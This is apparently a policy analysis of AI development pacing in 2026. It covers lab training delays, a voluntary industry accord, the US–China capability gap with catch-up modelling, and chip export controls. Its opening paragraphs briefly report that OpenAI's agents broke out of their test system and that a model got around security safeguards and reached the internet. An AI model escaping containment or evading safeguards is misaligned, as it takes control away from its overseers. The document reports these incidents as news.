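OpenAI slowed down before its rivals did, after its agents broke out of their test system in July. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the July incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack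 abilities.

The slowdown delayed Astra only briefly, and OpenAI had launched it by 11 September. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

Companies have been quicker to copy promises that don't limit their speed. Altman soon said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, Constantin (2026) reported on 12 September in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

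Amodei is a chief executive with an obvious interest in this account, but the matching promise on evaluators is consistent with it. He also concedes that the method works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A company that slows down enough to lose its lead would therefore lose some of its influence over the others.

In November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It also began a trial of its 14-day version of the waiting period for using new models in AI research. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks late would lower a company's chance of beating two evenly matched rivals from 33 to about 31 per cent.

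Delaying the training run delays dangerous AI by much less, because research and development continue in the meantime. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants to see in law would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

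It is too early to tell how rivals will respond to Anthropic's delay. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

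Neither company appears to have treated the other's trouble simply as a chance to race ahead. But OpenAI had its own security failures to deal with, and its delays came before Anthropic's, so they can't have been a reaction to Anthropic's. Outsiders would also struggle to tell if a rival sped up in response, since companies rarely publish how they divide their compute.

### An accord without a speed limit

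The nearest thing to a common rule in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and to have an internal team make sure these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide further checks. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

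Gan therefore expects the accord not to slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster. But it could reduce the danger if it led companies to take more care. If all three companies in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though they would also race harder by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. That is slightly lower than the 57 per cent that results when one company slows almost to a halt. However, the accord doesn't require companies to spend any particular amount on safety, and audits seem unlikely to bring about a fivefold increase.

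Adding a speed limit would be harder. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry. The article predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one. In Gan's model, a voluntary agreement on speed would not hold anyway, because each company would gain by breaking it.

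Competition law is another obstacle because regulators may object when rivals agree to hold back their products. Constantin reports that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Gan suggests that regulators could distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Foreign competition would limit even a binding rule for American companies. The rule that cuts the probability of catastrophe to 6 per cent delays the end of the takeoff by more than four years. If the companies could delay it by no more than 12 months, the top of Amodei's range for their lead over Chinese models, the best common rule in Gan's model would lower the probability from 75 to 47 per cent.

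## Whether a national slowdown lets a rival state catch up

A binding American rule would not restrict Chinese developers, so how long the rule could last depends on how quickly they would catch up. That depends partly on how far behind they are and partly on how much of their progress comes from American work. If a lot of it does, an American slowdown will slow them too.

### How far behind China is

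Estimates from 2026 of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from two or three months to about a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, ran nine benchmarks on DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind. In an Asia Society essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin put the gap at only two to three months.

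Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different tests. Developers can train for a public benchmark, and its questions may end up in their training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The comparison is relevant to China because most Chinese models are open-weight, though it isn't strictly between countries. Stanford's AI Index found the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), but that figure doesn't translate into months, and a small difference in scores can take a long time to close.

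The gap also varies by subject. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked first in front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see), ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

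Even a perfect test would show a different gap between Chinese and American models on different days, because each company releases a model only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models, so the gap is overstated or understated depending on which one it is compared with.

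Opinions can therefore change quickly. Until Kimi K3 came out, American leaders had taken comfort in estimates that they were 6 to 12 months ahead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute then wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", which is quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In September, American companies released a series of stronger models while Chinese developers released little of note.

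In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The Chinese columnist She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that the model would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*), presumably because American companies had released new ones. The same article reports that the model had matched an American one on a different index within 93 days.

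A lead of four to eight months is consistent with most of these measurements, but nobody can rule out three or ten.

### How much of China's progress depends on American work

If Chinese developers got all their progress from American models, an American slowdown would slow them just as much, and the United States wouldn't need a treaty. mtslive makes this argument in *America First* but calls it speculation. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

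American companies think a large share of China's progress comes from copying their models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes China's small gap with the United States to its researchers' talent, loopholes in the export controls on chips, and distillation. It describes Chinese laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States closes the loopholes and stops the distillation. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the lead at about eight months in August and cited an industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven. The American companies compete with cheaper Chinese models, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise copying.

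The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds some indirect evidence, suggesting that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. American models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their answers would have less to learn from.

Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's advances. Researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. Graylin argues that most or all labs distil their own models and each other's, but that Chinese labs are easier to catch because American companies can monitor who uses their closed models. Anyone can run an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines without its developer knowing. For example, the American company Cursor claimed to have trained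 its own coding model, but it was a fine-tuned version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. mtslive also acknowledges that American labs now use several techniques that Chinese labs pioneered.

This is a good answer to the charge that Chinese laboratories merely copy, but it doesn't show how fast they would progress if American models stopped improving. Even if both countries borrow from each other, the one that is behind may depend more on borrowing.

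The autumn of 2026 was a rough test. As She Zongming describes, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese developers then went more than two months without releasing a flagship model, which many people took as proof that they had depended on distillation. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had already attributed K3's gains to its own innovations in model architecture and in the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training.

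But neither side can conclude much from this. Two months is a short time to go without a flagship model. According to Franzen, K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned from American models before the defences improved. A better test would be a new Chinese model trained from scratch after American companies had made distillation difficult.

### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

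A follower can copy only what the leader has already done, so it has to do more of the work itself as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, a follower that is six months behind may therefore need more than six months to catch up.

Gan expresses this as a formula. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops. Each month, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, while diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. Then:

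Catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, this can be rewritten using only the length of the lead and p, the share of the follower's progress that came from diffusion:

Catch-up time = lead × ln(1/(1 − p)) / p

For different leads, the formula gives these catch-up times in months:

| Share of progress from diffusion | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 8-month lead |
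|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |

Amodei claims that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. That limit is therefore too strict if China borrows a lot from their AI work, and about right if it borrows little.

The formula assumes that the follower's own research moves at a steady speed. In Gan's two-country scenario, described earlier, research accelerates, but the result is similar. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up.

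These numbers closely match those of the AI Futures Project, which judged in August that the American lead was about 4 to 8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. But the model is not independent support for that judgement, because Gan started from its figures for the lead and the catch-up time and worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. Under the simple formula, a 12-month catch-up requires diffusion to supply about 94 per cent of China's progress if the lead is four months, 80 per cent if it is six, and 58 per cent if it is eight.

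The scenario also implies that the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could with 1.7 per cent of its compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has about 10 per cent as much AI compute as the United States. If Chinese researchers used that compute as productively as American ones, the follower would fall between two of Gan's alternative cases, in which it catches up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would need six months, or 4.4 if it also had as much compute as the leader. A year therefore looks optimistic for the United States, although research productivity also depends on things other than compute.

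A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research. In Gan's scenario, this requires only about 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute to go to capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But the best common rule for three competing companies, described in the previous section, would allow only 0.06 per cent. Under that rule, a foreign rival that kept racing would overtake them after about 13.6 months. Even a leader that stays ahead at a slow pace loses some of its lead, so it could not halt for as long later without being overtaken.

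### When a domestic rule raises the global risk

In Gan's scenario, a monthly risk ceiling and an older-model rule (which bars companies from using their newest models for AI research) make the leading country safer but the world more dangerous. The trailing country never slows down voluntarily, and it gains safety knowledge half as fast as a leader moving at full speed.

Without a rival, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's probability of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-model rule would lower it to 68 per cent. With the follower racing, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere rises from 80 to 97 per cent under the ceiling and to 87 per cent under the older-model rule.

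Other rules reduce the global risk. The middle column below shows how much of the total risk comes from catastrophes that start in the follower country. The last column shows results without Gan's assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff can end the danger from the other country's AI.

| Rule in the leading country | Global probability of catastrophe | Part that starts in the follower country | Global probability if the follower's danger continues |
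|---|---|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, freed compute serves customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Compute floor: 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Compute floor: 0.85% capability research, 25% safety | 67% | 64% | 67% |
| Older-model rule | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |

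A compute floor reserves minimum shares of a company's compute for safety research and for serving customers, which limits what is left for building stronger models. The AI Futures Project suggested reserving 25 per cent for safety and 70 per cent for customers, leaving 5 per cent for capability research. This was the best of the floors Gan compared.

The risk ceiling and the older-model rule backfire because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the follower get close at the most dangerous stage. Two countries then have extremely capable AI for a long time, and one of them knows much less about making it safe. Slowing down late would make sense for a country with no rivals.

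A pause at the beginning has the opposite effect. The leader gains compute during the pause, so it passes through the dangerous stage quickly and finishes before the follower has spent much time there. Most of the benefit comes from the safety research. Without it, the same pause lowers the global probability only to 71 per cent.

Gan's ranking conflicts with that of the AI Futures Project, which prefers a long-term rule that sets a risk ceiling enforced by outside assessors. It estimates that a ceiling could lower the risk from 75 to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead. It criticises compute floors because most of the time they add comes at low levels of capability, whereas a later slowdown would let researchers use much smarter AI for safety work. In Gan's scenario, a later slowdown has no such advantage because a month of safety research is equally productive whether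 the available AI is weak or strong. The AI Futures Project concedes that spending more time at lower levels might be better if rivals can easily steal or distil models.

The older-model rule has a further drawback when distillation is easy. According to the AI Futures Project, companies under the rule would probably release new models to the public before using them for their own AI research. The group counts this as an advantage because it gives society more warning. But Chinese laboratories could then distil a model, or use it for research, before its American developer was allowed to do the same.

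The last column of the table shows the results if the follower's AI remains dangerous after the leader has finished. The probability of catastrophe in a race is then 99 per cent, so the risk ceiling and the older-model rule no longer make things noticeably worse. Gan's warning about these rules therefore depends on the winner being able to end the danger. The benefit of a pause does too, since a 12-month pause lowers the probability only to 94 per cent if the winner cannot. The slowest compute floor does best in this column, at 67 per cent, partly because it also holds back a follower that relies on diffusion, which gives the follower more time to learn about safety.

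The follower's own safety also matters a lot in this case. If it learns as fast as a leader at full speed, the probability is 94 per cent in a race, 62 per cent with the leader's 12-month pause, and 51 per cent with a compute floor that allows 7.7 per cent for capability research. If it learns at half that speed but also adopts half of the leader's safety findings, the probability is 47 per cent with the pause and 35 per cent with the compute floor. A country that slows down would therefore have good reason to share its safety research with its rivals. Much of this sharing would happen automatically under the AI Futures Project's compute floor, because companies would have to publish most of the safety work that counts towards the minimum.

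A slower takeoff would make a unilateral pause less useful. If the takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best unilateral pause would lower the global probability from 87 to 49 per cent, and the leader would have to begin it almost 15 months in. Gan also fixes the follower's plans in advance, so the follower can't respond to an American pause with a crash programme or a pause of its own.

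### Using a lead of uncertain length

In *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed what he called a surgical pause. The leading developers would continue until just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the best models to study, and then pause for slightly less than the length of their lead. If China were two years behind, the pause would last just under two years. Alexander admitted that nobody may know how large the lead is or when AI is about to become dangerous. Supporters recommend being very conservative about both.

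In Gan's scenario, the 12-month pause gives the lowest global probability, 29 per cent, but the follower has caught up by the time it ends, which leaves the leader no margin for error. The best compute floor gives 41 per cent, but the follower would always need at least 4.5 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Because credible estimates of the American lead differ by several months, the compute floor may be the better choice despite the higher probability.

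A leader that misjudges its lead might still finish first, though. In one of Gan's examples, the leader stops for 36 months while the follower advances and overtakes it. The leader still finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because its compute has kept growing and the follower no longer has anyone to copy. But this holds only if the follower's own research is as weak as Gan assumes. Finishing first would also help little if the follower could use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage, for example through cyberattacks or military force.

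The best date to start a slowdown is also uncertain, because it depends on how long the takeoff would last, and a government would have to choose before it knew that.

The AI Futures Project would not fix the length of the slowdown in advance. It thinks China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe, or that a deal might become possible later, when American regulators would have useful experience. If neither happened and Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. This plan is more flexible than a surgical pause, and it would not be pointless if China at first refused to slow down.

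It is hard to notice in time that a rival is catching up. The public release of Kimi K3 changed many people's view of the lead in a day, but a developer could keep a stronger model secret and use it for research. The country that slowed down could also decide to speed up at the worst moment. Belrose, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, predicted that as countries outside a pause caught up, political pressure to end it would make a gradual restart difficult and a dangerous, sudden one more likely. The AI Futures Project itself says it is highly uncertain how low a domestic slowdown can bring the risk, because the United States doesn't control the trailing developers.

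A government could reduce this difficulty by agreeing in advance what would trigger a restart and how fast companies could then go. It could also choose a compute floor instead of a full pause, since relaxing the floor a little would be less disruptive than restarting everything. But the government would still need good intelligence about unreleased Chinese models.

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to extend its lead through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A longer lead would make it easier for American companies to justify moving compute from automated AI research to safety. The think tank does not recommend a general slowdown now, but it wants the government to prepare thresholds for particularly risky kinds of automated research and to slow only those activities if companies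 cross them.

In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion would increase the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. The same 12-month pause would then leave the global probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent rather than 29, and extending the pause to use the extra time would lower it to 18 per cent. If the follower's own research were slowed by a quarter instead, the longest possible pause would lower the probability only to 24 per cent.

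But how much better security helps depends on how much copying there is. If the leader is six months ahead and the follower gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion, cutting the rate of diffusion by 10 per cent adds about 19 days to the catch-up time under Gan's simpler formula. If the follower gets only half of its progress from diffusion, the same cut adds about a week. People who believe that China mostly copies therefore have reason to expect more from security measures than people persuaded by Graylin do.

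A single theft of model weights could wipe out the whole lead at once. The Institute for Progress says that AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing them. If so, an American company that races to build a model capable of automating AI research might lose it to China almost immediately, and the United States would have taken the risks of going fast without gaining much of a lead. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while rushing to improve security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when superhuman AI arrives than racing would.

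The argument works only if security can improve quickly enough. Graylin thinks that keeping software and know-how secret is almost impossible, and cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. A theft might also go unnoticed, and the United States could then plan a year-long pause around a lead it no longer had. If companies keep developing AI at full speed until security is good enough, they may also reach the dangerous stage before anyone has used the lead to slow down. The AI Futures Project would avoid this by improving security and slowing development at the same time.

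## United States chip export controls and China's own chip industry

Nearly every plan for lengthening the American lead over China includes tighter controls on chip exports. Critics object that these controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, because they give Chinese chipmakers a market with little foreign competition and a strong reason to improve. Some critics add that the chip shortage led Chinese laboratories to use their computing power more efficiently.

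### Chips and the machines that make them

American controls cover both finished AI chips and the machines used to make them. A ban on finished chips reduces the computing power available to Chinese AI companies within months, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers those companies as customers. A ban on the machines has little effect on AI companies at first, but later it limits how many chips Chinese factories can make and how good those chips are.

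The most important of these machines are for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Factories without them can make some fairly advanced chips with older machines, but at higher cost and with more defects. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. A country could therefore design good processors and still produce few usable AI chips.

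Controls on finished chips alone would create demand for Chinese substitutes and do nothing to stop Chinese factories from meeting it. Much of the disagreement about China's development of its own chip industry is over how effectively the controls on chipmaking machines limit those factories.

### How the rules changed

Modern controls on chipmaking machines began before those on AI chips. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late-2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that American officials persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel a licence to export EUV equipment to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors. In December 2020 the United States added SMIC to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to.

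The broad controls followed on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment and some foreign goods made with American technology, and they required Americans to get a licence for certain work in the chip industry (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026, *Throwing sand in the chips*). Nvidia then sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as its banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

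*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists two later expansions of the controls, on 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. The 2023 rule stopped sales of the H800 and covered more chipmaking equipment. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating speed. The 2024 rule restricted more chipmaking machines, as well as high-bandwidth memory.

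American policy alternated between tightening and loosening chip export controls in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025), Nvidia disclosed that the government had blocked exports of its H20 chip, and AMD reported the same about its MI308. The administration relented that summer. On 8 December President Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

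On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule to review applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). BIS had previously reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The presumption of denial still applies to anyone sending such chips to China from a third country. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported that the head of BIS,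 Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

By then China was also restricting purchases of American chips. The White House adviser David Sacks said in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, that China was rejecting the H200. A second CSIS paper, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, describes the government as encouraging companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and reportedly planning to cap imports.

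Some Chinese companies bought them anyway. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped but did not explain why or for how long. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

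The latest American rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

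### Did the controls create a protected market?

For decades the Chinese government urged companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred foreign ones because those were better. China has also put an estimated $150 billion of public funds into its chip industry since 2014. It aimed to supply 70 per cent of its own chips by the end of 2025 but reached only about 30 per cent.

CSIS argues in its paper on localization that the controls succeeded where this policy had failed because they made foreign supply unreliable. A data-centre operator that fears losing access to foreign chips has a reason to accept a worse Chinese chip now. Its orders give the chipmaker revenue and practice, and the chipmaker has the same reason to try Chinese machines. Before the controls, Chinese firms supplied about 10 to 15 per cent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Their share rose from 25 per cent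 in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above the official target of 30 per cent. It reached 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition, two steps that carve and build up a chip's layers.

The earlier CSIS paper counters that China was trying to become self-sufficient long before 2022. A 2006 national plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for individual machines, including a Chinese EUV machine before 2030. The equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021 alone. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese equipment companies had grown very fast since 2015, and growth slowed somewhat after 2021, which is evidence against the controls having set off a boom.

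The paper also points out that open trade can build up a rival. China came to dominate the manufacture of solar cells and the machines that make them, even though there were no American export controls on either. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 per cent of its parts locally, and its suppliers also serve Tesla's Chinese competitors. In chips, foreign equipment companies trained their Chinese customers and sometimes did contract research for them on advanced manufacturing. The October 2022 rules ended much of that help. Controls can therefore make it harder for a country to build its own industry, even as they increase its desire to do so.

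One of the paper's examples supports the critics, though. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including some at its suppliers, to remove American technology from its production. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time. It was reacting to the United States cutting off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips the year before. YMTC's response suggests that much of China's incentive to build its own chip industry came from the first few controls. If so, it is now too late to avoid that effect, and each later rule adds less to China's motivation than critics assume.

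The newer equipment figures also weaken the reply. By the earlier paper's count, Chinese firms supplied only 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, or 15 per cent on another estimate. Even allowing for different ways of counting, most of the growth seems to have come after the strictest controls. But according to the newer paper, these equipment sales were probably for making older types of chip, so they show little about whether China can make advanced AI chips without foreign machines.

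### What would have happened anyway

Neither side can settle the question by comparing China's chip industry before and after 2022, because Chinese subsidies, a worldwide AI boom and American controls overlapped, and companies stockpiled foreign goods before new rules arrived. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers need a comparison group of firms or products that were not subject to them but would otherwise have followed the same trend as the restricted ones. They can then subtract the change in that group from the change in the restricted group, a method known as difference-in-differences. If research spending rose by 80 per cent among restricted firms and by 30 per cent among the others, the estimated effect would be 50 percentage points.

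*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparison group from an older case. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had proposed covering 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

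The restricted firms' imports of these goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, and their imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The effect grew over time and was concentrated in firms not owned by the state. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled, although the probability that a supplier filed any such application rose by only 4.4 percentage points.

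This is the best causal evidence for the critics. But officials had dropped products partly because those products mattered less to the military or because China could get them elsewhere, so the two groups of firms may already have differed. A patent application also doesn't prove that a firm can make what it used to import. And few of the goods on the 2007 list were probably as hard to copy as an EUV machine.

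Studies disagree about the effects of the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The fall came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, and firms that already held many patents were less affected. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found a related loss of contact, with American patent applications in China falling by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields relative to other fields.

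*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) looked at listed companies' finances. Revenue fell by 58 per cent on average and employment by 33 per cent. The losses grew with time, and by the fifth year revenue was down 82 per cent. The companies' solvency did not change significantly, but the sample included only firms that kept reporting for at least three years, so it would have missed many that failed.

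Albertson and colleagues also review several papers that found more innovation among listed firms, the opposite of what Cao and colleagues found. Some of those papers measure research intensity, the ratio of research spending to sales. This ratio can mislead here because it rises when sales fall. If a company's revenue falls by 58 per cent and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity more than doubles.

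The findings are most consistent for suppliers. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patenting in the fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, and Liu and colleagues found a much larger response among suppliers. A company that loses its foreign inputs may well shrink, while the Chinese firms that hope to replace those inputs work harder.

None of these studies measures what the October 2022 controls did to Chinese innovation. Cao and colleagues' sample ends in 2021, and Albertson and colleagues studied only firms with three years of accounts after their listing. A researcher could compare Chinese progress on chips just above the American performance limits with progress on similar chips just below them, or compare machines China can no longer buy with machines it still can. But fear of future controls could also affect the comparison group, as it affected YMTC.

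Bonnet and colleagues use monthly trade data on 32 product categories from 2017 to August 2024 to estimate the effects of the American controls from 2020 to 2023. They estimate that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21 per cent but had no clear effect on US exports of chipmaking equipment. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66.2 per cent, or roughly $11 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan, but Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell.

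This apparently large leakage through American allies is less damaging to the controls than it seems, because the broad trade categories mix advanced machines with older ones that remained legal, and Chinese factories were buying ahead of expected bans. In July 2024 ASML's chief executive told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb all they had bought. Still, stockpiled foreign machines can keep making chips for years, so even strict controls on machines take a long time to have their full effect.

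### What China can make now

Chinese companies now supply about half of the AI chips sold in China. The research firm TrendForce projected a domestic share of 50 per cent for 2026, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that it had passed that level. Figures for the first half of the year from another research firm, IDC, appear in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026):

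| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | 19% |

The five Chinese companies in the table account for 47 per cent. The remaining 19 per cent includes six smaller Chinese suppliers, so the total domestic share is between 47 and 66 per cent.

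Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, which implies a drop of about 530,000. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Huawei's growth therefore made up for at most about half of Nvidia's decline, though other Chinese companies grew as well.

Counting chips also exaggerates how far China has replaced American computing power. Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, but it says they are comparable to Nvidia's H20, and one Nvidia H200 calculates nearly as fast as seven H20s. IDC did not specify which chips made up Nvidia's 34 per cent market share or whether they included the newer B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

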